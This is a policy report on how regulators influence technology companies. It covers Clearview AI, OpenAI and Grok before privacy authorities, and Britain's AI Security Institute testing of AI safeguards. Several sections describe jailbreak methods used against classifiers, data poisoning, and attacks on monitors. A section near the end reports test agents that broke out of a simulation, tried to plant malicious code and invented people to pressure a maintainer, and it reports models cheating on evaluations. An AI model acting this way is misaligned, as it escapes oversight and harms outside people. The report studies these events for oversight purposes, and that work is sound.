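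Real-time bidding and cookie banners are parts of the same business, and the GDPR's maximum fines apply to both. Banners have improved a great deal, but the auctions behind them have changed much less. A likely reason is that an inspector can test a banner in minutes, whereas tracing what dozens of companies did with the data takes access, expertise and time.

The level of enforcement does not explain how companies organise themselves either. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* classes both Germany and Spain as countries with high enforcement activity. Spain's authority recently fined the carmaker SEAT for placing cookies without consent, and a German court ruled that two ways to accept and a settings button were not enough for a publisher's banner. Yet Bamberger and Mulligan had found the strongest privacy management in Germany, while Spanish companies tended towards compliance processes. Their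 interviews are more than a decade old, so Spanish companies may have changed since. If they have not, fines alone did not move responsibility for privacy out of the legal department.

The evidence conflicts partly because the studies measure success differently. Orders and fines work well when the regulator wants a specific change that it can check, such as adding a button. They are less reliable at making a company look for problems that no rule has described. An expert regulator with room for judgement seems to do better at that, provided it can act when a company ignores it. AI safety depends heavily on this kind of search, because testers often do not know in advance which dangerous abilities a new model will have. A law that only required developers to file a risk assessment could easily produce a well-written document for every model but little change in how developers build them.

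## Clearview AI and OpenAI before privacy authorities with different powers

Clearview AI and OpenAI have each faced several privacy authorities over much the same conduct. Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from the web without asking anyone, and OpenAI used personal information to train and run ChatGPT. Some of the authorities could only recommend changes, while others could issue orders and fines. This difference in powers explains less about the outcomes than one might expect, even though comparing cases with the same company and practice should make its effect easier to see.

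### Clearview leaves Canada

Clearview is an American company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police forces. The software converts each face it collects into a numerical code. When a client uploads a photograph, the software looks for similar codes and returns the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. By early 2021 Clearview's database held more than three billion images, almost certainly including millions from Canada, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021).

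Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened that investigation in February 2020, after press reports about the company. Canada was a very small market for Clearview, with 48 accounts at police forces and other organisations and only one paying customer, the federal police. In March Clearview suspended all its Canadian users except the federal police. In July it suspended the federal police contract too and left the country, the business news site The Logic reported.

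In October 2020 the four authorities told Clearview what they were considering. They wanted it to stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting and using images of people there, and delete those it already had. Clearview rejected their findings and argued that Canadian law did not apply to it. It said it might stay out of Canada for another two years and try to limit its use of images it could identify as Canadian, but it wanted the authorities to suspend the investigation and not publish a report. The authorities published their report in February 2021.

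Clearview had withdrawn from a market with one paying customer before anyone ordered it to, but it refused the changes that threatened its product. The reason for the withdrawal is uncertain. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations, but his three partners could issue orders, and the press was covering the company closely. Clearview's offer to make concessions in exchange for silence suggests that it was worried about publicity.

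### A change it called impossible

The authorities wrote again in April 2021 and warned that the three provinces would turn to binding orders. Clearview offered to stay out of Canada for another 18 months. It called the other two recommendations "impossible to execute", because a photograph does not show where the person in it lives.

Michael McEvoy, then British Columbia's commissioner, had reason to doubt this. Illinois's biometric data law lets people sue for damages, and several had sued Clearview in 2020. To avoid an injunction, the company told the court that it had blocked searches of photographs located in Illinois, was cancelling every account there, and would no longer analyse new images whose data linked them to the state. McEvoy asked why it could not do the same for British Columbia. Clearview answered that this "simply cannot be done" and that the Illinois measures relied on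 very rough clues, such as the word "Chicago".

In the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08*, McEvoy concluded that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". He prohibited Clearview from offering its service in the province and ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting British Columbians' images without consent and to delete those it had. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021) announced the order on 14 December 2021, together with those of Quebec and Alberta. Clearview was right that accuracy was a problem, since location data would miss many photographs. The "best efforts" wording allowed for this, but McEvoy expected at least the safeguards that Illinois had received.

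The Illinois measures are the most useful evidence in the case because they concern the same company, database and practice. Within months, lawsuits that could cost Clearview money at home had led it to make a change that it refused to make for four Canadian authorities. In May 2022 it settled another Illinois case, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

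But even American courts have struggled to make Clearview pay. The company could not afford to pay damages to a large group of people who had sued it, so it offered them a 23 per cent stake in the company. A federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026 because the lawyers had not represented everyone involved, as Bilyk reported in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (2026).

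Clearview challenged all three Canadian orders. Under British Columbia's privacy law, a company that challenges an order by the deadline does not have to comply until a judge decides otherwise, so the province's order at first had little more force than a recommendation. A judge upheld it in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia did the same in February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

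The appeal judges held that the province's law still applied after Clearview left, because the company was still collecting facial images of people there. They suspected that Clearview had left because of the investigation, and they quoted an Alberta judge who had objected to the idea that a company could "escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction". That judge had upheld Alberta's order in May 2025, but he also ruled that the province's consent rules restricted the use of public web pages too broadly.

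In Quebec, the court had ruled on Clearview's request for confidentiality but not on the order itself, according to the Ontario Bar Association. In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear its appeal from British Columbia. The court's online record of the case, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), still showed no decision on that request in early June.

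The commissioners have won the main point in both provinces where judges have ruled. It took them more than four years, and there is no public sign that Clearview has deleted any Canadian images. A court could hold Clearview in contempt if it ignores a final ruling, but the company has no Canadian customers to lose and no known assets in Canada to seize.

### Five European fines

Between 2022 and 2024, five European authorities fined Clearview a little over €100 million in total. They also ordered it to change its practices, and most ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries.

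| Authority | Decision | Fine | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in court |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 | No known payment |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | No known payment |

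France's CNIL followed every step of its usual procedure. It sent Clearview a formal notice in late 2021 and got no reply. It then imposed the fine and ordered Clearview to stop collecting data and delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. In 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million for 52 days of that penalty. Similar measures had made Google redesign its cookie banner. Clearview mostly ignored the CNIL, although it had met the Canadian investigators and answered their letters.

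When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unenforceable" and said the company had no office or customers in the European Union. He may be right in practice, because American courts generally do not collect other countries' regulatory fines. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe.

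Clearview has fought the British fine in court instead. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because the company worked only for foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision two years later. The Court of Appeal heard the jurisdiction dispute in October 2026, more than four years after the fine, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour or only its clients do, and whether working for foreign governments puts it outside the scope of British law.

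Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It does not record which country a face comes from, so thoroughly removing one country's images might mean dismantling much of the database. If Clearview is right, this helps explain why fines did not persuade it, since a company will risk almost any fine to avoid closing down.

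Australia, which issued an order but no fine, had no more success. In 2021 its privacy authority ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023, which left the order in force, but a year later the authority decided to take no further action.

Clearview's database kept growing throughout. It held 30 billion images by 2023, according to an Australian ruling cited by the appeal court in British Columbia, and about 60 billion by the summer of 2026. Vlačihová's Czech article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") describes the case as a test of European enforcement that is going badly.

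Authorities have done better against Clearview's customers. Sweden's authority fined the national police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the software. Canada's federal commissioner found that the federal police had broken the law by searching Clearview's database, and the force agreed to follow his recommendations even though it disputed the finding. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines for using the service. This pressure has probably helped close Canada and much of Europe to Clearview, but police elsewhere can still search for Canadians and French people whose faces remain in the database.

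### Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no office in the European Union. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Ten days later Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data, without hearing the company first. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

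In mid-April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. The company had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object, let them correct or delete false statements about themselves, and ask users their age.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, created an objection form for people across Europe and added an age check for Italian users. It refused a request to correct false statements, saying it was technically unable to do so, and offered to delete them instead. The Garante accepted this for the time being and kept pressing for a stronger age check.

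Users outside Italy also got some of the benefit. Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave all users a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have already planned this, but the timing suggests that Italy's order at least sped it up.

The fine that followed achieved much less. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered the company to run a media campaign about how it trains its models. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. The ruling cancelled both the fine and the media campaign,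 OpenAI's law firm, WSGR, noted in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

In reasons published in May 2026, the court held that the Garante had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, but it did not clear the company of the breaches. OpenAI had moved its European service to an Irish company in early 2024, so by the time the Garante decided on the fine, the GDPR gave Ireland's authority a stronger claim to the case.

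### Three years of investigation in Canada

Canada's federal commissioner opened his own investigation of ChatGPT a few days after the Italian order, and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta soon joined him.

| Date | Italy | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Emergency order; OpenAI blocks Italian users | |
| April 2023 | OpenAI makes changes and ChatGPT returns | Federal commissioner opens investigation |
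| May 2023 | | Three provinces join |
| November 2024 | Garante decides on a €15 million fine | |
| March 2025 | Court suspends the fine | |
| March 2026 | Court annuls the fine | |
| May 2026 | | Authorities publish findings |

The Canadian authorities found that OpenAI had collected far too much information to train its models, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT probe finds* (2026). OpenAI had not obtained proper consent, and people could not see, correct or delete the information it held about them. The authorities also thought the company had done too little to acknowledge ChatGPT's inaccuracies, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

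Dufresne, the federal commissioner, described OpenAI as open and responsive, and the company made commitments about its future practice. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada presented the outcome as better protection for Canadians' personal information. OpenAI's attitude was very different from Clearview's. The company had millions of Canadian users to keep, and the authorities were not asking it to give up its product.

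It is less clear how much the investigation itself achieved. OpenAI had begun accepting objections and deletion requests from Europeans in 2023, after the Italian order, so extending similar rights to Canadians may have been a fairly small step. The investigation also concentrated on ChatGPT's early models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, and OpenAI had released several newer generations by the time the findings came out.

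Thorough investigations of a new technology are slow everywhere. The Garante took 19 months from its emergency order to decide on the fine, but it could stop the practice before investigating. ChatGPT stayed available in Canada while the authorities there investigated.

### Grok and the refused suspension

Canada's federal commissioner moved much faster in 2026 against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025, xAI made it easier for people on X, Musk's social network, to edit other users' pictures with Grok. Users began making sexual images of real people, especially women and children. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

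Dufresne opened his investigation on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The companies had already made their main technical changes on 8 and 14 January, so his investigation cannot have caused them. By 14 January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, had begun an investigation that could lead to a large fine. The British and Irish privacy authorities, which can impose fines, opened investigations in February, also too late to have caused the January changes.

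X told Dufresne that these changes had roughly halved the number of violations, but did not say what the number had been. He concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. He made five recommendations, and they accepted four:

- a formal process for spotting privacy risks in new products
- yearly audits by an outside body
- regular checks for sexual deepfakes
- a progress report on clearer warnings and better assessments.

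They also promised to send Dufresne evidence every quarter, but they refused to suspend the image tool pending proof that it was safe. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to the Canadian radio station CJME.

He had argued that a suspension would give the companies an incentive to fix the problem quickly. Italy's order gave OpenAI that incentive, because the company had to meet the Garante's conditions to get its Italian users back. xAI, by contrast, could keep its tool running while it reported on progress. Like Clearview, it accepted less demanding recommendations but refused the one that would have taken its product away.

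The case also supports the worry that developers can file risk assessments without reducing risk. Before the scandal, xAI recognised in a privacy assessment that people might misuse Grok to create sexual images, but it rated the occasional creation of sexual deepfakes as a low risk because of its existing safeguards. Users then got around those safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". An outside tester with pre-release access might well have found that weakness, though xAI would still have had to act on the warning.

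### Presence, revenue and speed

France could fine Clearview and order it to delete data, yet it got no more out of the company than Canada's federal commissioner, who could do neither. Clearview's lack of a local presence explains much of this, since an authority cannot easily collect money from a company with nothing in the country. But companies with local offices do not always pay promptly either. Ireland's privacy authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, many on technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, and has received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes it. A company may change its practices long before it pays, so unpaid fines do not prove that the authority has had no effect.

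OpenAI had no office in the European Union in March 2023 and still obeyed Italy's order within a day. If anything, the lack of an office made it more vulnerable, because any national authority could act against it. The Irish company it later set up helped it defeat the fine. Whether a company changes its conduct therefore seems to depend less on having a local office than on wanting to keep doing business in the country.

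OpenAI's revenue in Italy at the time also understates what it stood to lose. The company complained that the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period, which puts that revenue at less than €1 million. The greater risk was that other countries would follow Italy's ban. Two weeks after the order, Europe's privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

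In January 2025, Italy's privacy authority used the same emergency power against the Chinese developer DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI, but with much less success. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still use its website. DeepSeek and OpenAI probably differed most in how much they wanted a lasting business in Europe.

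The cost of complying also mattered. OpenAI could add notices, forms and an age question in a few weeks. If the Garante had told it to retrain its models without Italians' data, it might have stayed out of Italy, much as Clearview stayed out of Canada. The Italian order is good evidence that suddenly losing access to a market can force a company to make quick, inexpensive changes, but not that it can force expensive ones.

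The order worked quickly mainly because delay hurt OpenAI, whereas in most investigations and appeals delay favours the company. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, OpenAI lost users each week. However, an authority acting this fast can easily be wrong. The Garante cut off a popular service before hearing from its owner, and OpenAI chose to comply rather than ask a court whether the order was justified.

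The leading AI developers resemble OpenAI in 2023 more than Clearview, because they want to sell almost everywhere. Any British plan to bind foreign developers would depend on their wish to sell in Britain. But a government can credibly threaten to shut a company out only if it is willing to go without the product. Italy blocked ChatGPT when it was four months old. A government that blocked a leading model today would also cut off the businesses and public services that now rely on it.

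## What Britain's AI Security Institute has changed by testing models

Unlike Italy's privacy authority, which forced ChatGPT off the market, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to remove a model. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both credited it with specific improvements that made their products harder to misuse. Both companies wanted that anyway. There is much less evidence that AISI has changed anything a developer wanted to keep.

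### From access to publication

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025, according to its director's article *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The government's partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere include commitments to work with the institute.

A company that agrees to a test gives AISI much more access than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how testers examined its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some protections removed. It let them switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also disabled the system that would normally have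 banned their accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The company gave testers models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. It also shared design documents, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding.

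Such openness, especially about known weaknesses, supports Stoddart's argument that companies confide more in an adviser than in a body that can punish them.

After an attack succeeds, the testers report it privately, the developer changes its safeguards, and the testers try again. OpenAI began working with AISI in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic and its government testers kept in touch daily during critical phases.

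Publication comes last and leaves out a great deal, because detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard would help the people it is meant to stop, and developers want to keep their designs secret. AISI's announcement of the 2025 work, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The public therefore depends largely on developers to learn what was fixed, and developers have little reason to publicize any problems that remain.

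### The documented fixes

Much of the work concerned "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. Anthropic's main defence against them is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers.

| Developer | What the testers found | What the developer reported in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | False statements in a request could get it past the classifiers | Fixed the weakness |
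| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers | Redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Users could disguise harmful requests in several ways | Improved detection |
| Anthropic | An automated system could turn a weak attack into a strong one | Was still using the results to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks could evade its monitoring | Strengthened the monitoring and measured it against those jailbreaks |
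| OpenAI | Some harmful content could pass through the product unchecked | Changed the product's settings |

The redesign at Anthropic is the most substantial of these changes. The company said the discovery led it to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than block only that one jailbreak. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers, but it did not say how many.

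Both companies might have found some of these weaknesses without AISI. OpenAI had other outside testers, and its testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours in total. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report weaknesses. But few other testers had such deep access, and OpenAI said this access let AISI find some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. That makes it more likely that AISI found weaknesses the companies would otherwise have missed, though it also means that attackers were less likely to exploit those failures.

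The American institute, CAISI, deserves part of the credit. Anthropic mostly referred to "government red-teamers" without saying which government they worked for, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its fixes resulted from British testing. In a notice, NIST, the American standards agency, attributed the improvements at both Anthropic and OpenAI to CAISI's research, carried out in partnership with AISI. OpenAI's account is clearer, because it credits the British testers with the work on biological safeguards and describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent separately.

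The often-repeated figure of "dozens of vulnerabilities" adds less to this record than it seems to, because it probably includes many of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had already described. Beaumont attributes the figure more narrowly to biosecurity tests with those two companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute it to tests before release, citing the 2025–26 accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department. But some of the vulnerabilities came to light after release, since Anthropic said that testers found problems both before and after deployment.

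In the accounts, the department's most senior official credits AISI with testing more than 30 models, securing access agreements with the major developers and employing over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). These figures measure activity rather than what the testing changed. Counts of vulnerabilities are not much more informative without some indication of how serious each one was. Beaumont's review also mentions a project with the security company Gray Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), but the count alone does not show how useful the project was compared with the biosecurity tests.

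The AI Security Institute has published many more findings in 2026, according to its list of posts. In July it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that developers use inside their own companies, which extended its work beyond the products they sell. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Findings like these could lead a developer to retrain a model or restrict its use, but they are evidence of influence only if the developer does so.

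### From minutes to hours

The safeguards have become much harder to defeat. In the spring of 2024, AISI found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it tested (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). AISI's review of its first two years of testing, published in December 2025, found that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

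The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. But safeguards varied in strength between models, and the testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

These figures show that some safeguards improved, but not how much AISI contributed. Developers were strengthening their defences for their own reasons throughout this period, with help from internal staff, CAISI and other outside testers. Even if companies that worked with AISI improved more than those that did not, this would not prove that cooperation was the cause, because the companies that cooperate most closely may also be the ones that already cared most about safeguards.

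This measure could err in either direction. AISI's experts have probably become better at breaking safeguards, in which case the increase from minutes to hours understates the improvement. But developers have also seen the institute's attacks and trained their defences against them, so a safeguard might hold up better against AISI's team than against someone using different methods.

Repeated tests of OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2025 provide better evidence because they followed the same safeguards over a few months. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger many warnings, which would probably get their account banned. OpenAI was making other improvements at the same time, so this comparison cannot completely isolate AISI's contribution.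 A team that had not seen the earlier attacks could isolate it more convincingly by testing the safeguards immediately before and after each fix.

The gains may not last either. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can automate most of this work, the number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model is a weaker measure of its safety.

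### Fixes that companies wanted

The documented fixes all burdened developers less than serious misuse of their models would. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer would face lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, apart from the harm itself. Redesigning a safeguard takes engineers' time, and stricter filters may annoy some legitimate users, but neither company had to give up a product.

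Privacy cases suggest that a developer's cooperation is a poor guide to how it will respond to more demanding requests. xAI, for example, accepted most of the Canadian commissioner's recommendations on Grok but refused to suspend its image tool. A similar test for AISI would be whether a developer changed its plans because of the institute's findings, by delaying or cancelling a release or restricting who could use a model.

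Beaumont's review and OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with the institute describe no such case. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* does state that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". That could mean that a company postponed a launch, or only that it read the results before going ahead as planned.

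OpenAI said it had deliberately not tied AISI's biosecurity testing to any single launch. This probably made the testing more useful, because the testers could keep working on the same safeguards after a product came out. But it also meant the collaboration had no fixed point at which a bad result would delay a release.

AISI's testing may have kept a model off the market, though there is no public example. A developer has little reason to announce that a government body found its model too dangerous to sell, and AISI would damage its relationship with the company by announcing it. Outsiders could see that Canada's Privacy Commissioner had influenced Bell because he publicised the company's refusal before it gave way. AISI settles its disagreements in private, so outsiders might never learn of a major success, or of a developer rejecting an important recommendation.

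AISI could reveal more without publishing dangerous details. Without naming companies, it could report how many serious weaknesses it found in a year, how many the developers fixed before release, and how many remained open after six months. Some developers might object, but the figures would show whether they act on findings that take time to address. None of the published accounts show this.

### Shared software, methods and advice

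Some of AISI's influence comes from sharing its testing tools, which does not require access to unreleased models. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, free for anyone to use. A tester can use Inspect to give a model a set of tasks, let it use tools or hold a long conversation, and have another model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests and tools for isolating AI agents during a test and examining what they did.

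Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Beaumont says companies and academics use it too. Shared software makes testing cheaper for a new institute and makes it easier for one team to repeat another's work. Developers also find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result if they can run the same test themselves.

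Inspect has changed how people test models. Its effect on the models is indirect, since a developer that measures a danger more accurately still has to decide what to do about it. But if a developer stopped cooperating with AISI, everyone else could still use Inspect to test any model available to the public.

The institute's research can also influence developers whose models it has never tested. In October 2025 it published a study of "data poisoning" with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from. The three organisations found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had thought. Any developer can respond by checking its data more carefully, though nobody knows how many have.

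In July 2026 the international network of AI institutes completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI has since set out practices that it wants developers themselves to follow, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said it did not want to "mandate requirements" but hoped its work could later inform formal technical standards. Informing standards may turn out to be AISI's most important route to influence, because a government, court or large customer could eventually insist on a standard that began as advice.

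According to its founding paper, AISI's research was also meant to inform policy in Britain and abroad. In 2025 it ran exercises and briefings to help national security officials and other departments prepare for more capable models. It can tell ministers, for example, that in two years models went from completing fewer than 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks to completing about half.

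Ministers clearly value the institute's advice, since DSIT's budget included £240 million for the institute. It is harder to tell what they have done differently because of it, as much of the advice is confidential and Britain has passed no law on frontier models. Still, the advice could make the background threat of legislation more credible, because developers know that a government that understands how they test and protect their models is better able to write rules for them.

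### The institute's own accident

AISI's credibility suffered in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing tried to attack real people and organisations. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To see what they were capable of, the institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one in five, compared with about one in 12 across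 all seven models.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no system to monitor the agents as they worked, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits.

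AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. On 21 July it had already published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which gave it good reason to expect that an agent with internet access might look for a way around the task.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it could resume most of its testing, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

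The accident matters for AISI's influence because developers trust it with models whose protections they have removed. AISI also advises developers on how to contain AI agents, and its advice is less persuasive after it failed to contain its own. But a week after discovering the accident, it published an account that included a technical report and a frank list of its mistakes. The public knows more about this failure than about most of the weaknesses AISI has found in companies' products.

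Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, September 2026). Still, the accident does not seem to have ended their cooperation. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (AISI's is *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

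## How voluntary access to models was given, missed and withheld, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the leading developers made three sets of public promises about safety testing, which governments accepted in place of binding rules. The developers kept those promises unevenly. In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of a release for the first time, and the US government reportedly asked developers to withhold further models.

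### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included letting people inside and outside the companies attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

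Slaughter and May noted that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitment gave little detail about what the testing would involve or who would do it. A company could therefore comply without changing anything.

In a statement on testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, presented this as a breakthrough. But the statement set no deadlines and did not specify how much access government testers should get, or how long before a launch they should get it.

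In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. They promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such a framework.

The Seoul text was weaker on outside testing. Companies would consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outsiders such as independent testers, the companies' home governments and other bodies those governments thought suitable. An American company could therefore meet this commitment by letting only American officials test a model. AISI had no separate right to test models under the text, even though Britain co-hosted the summit.

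### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful study of these promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the 16 companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

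The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple scored 13.3. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
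| Test for every type of risk the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

Companies did best at describing their models' abilities, which also helps them sell the models. They did much worse at sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for that, because they had signed agreements letting the American institute test their models directly.

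The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Google got no credit for sharing information with governments, although Politico had reported in April 2024 that its AI division, Google DeepMind, let AISI test its best models before their full release. Companies are also justified in withholding some details. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17 per cent, but describing the defences in detail could help a thief.

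Other scores were too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

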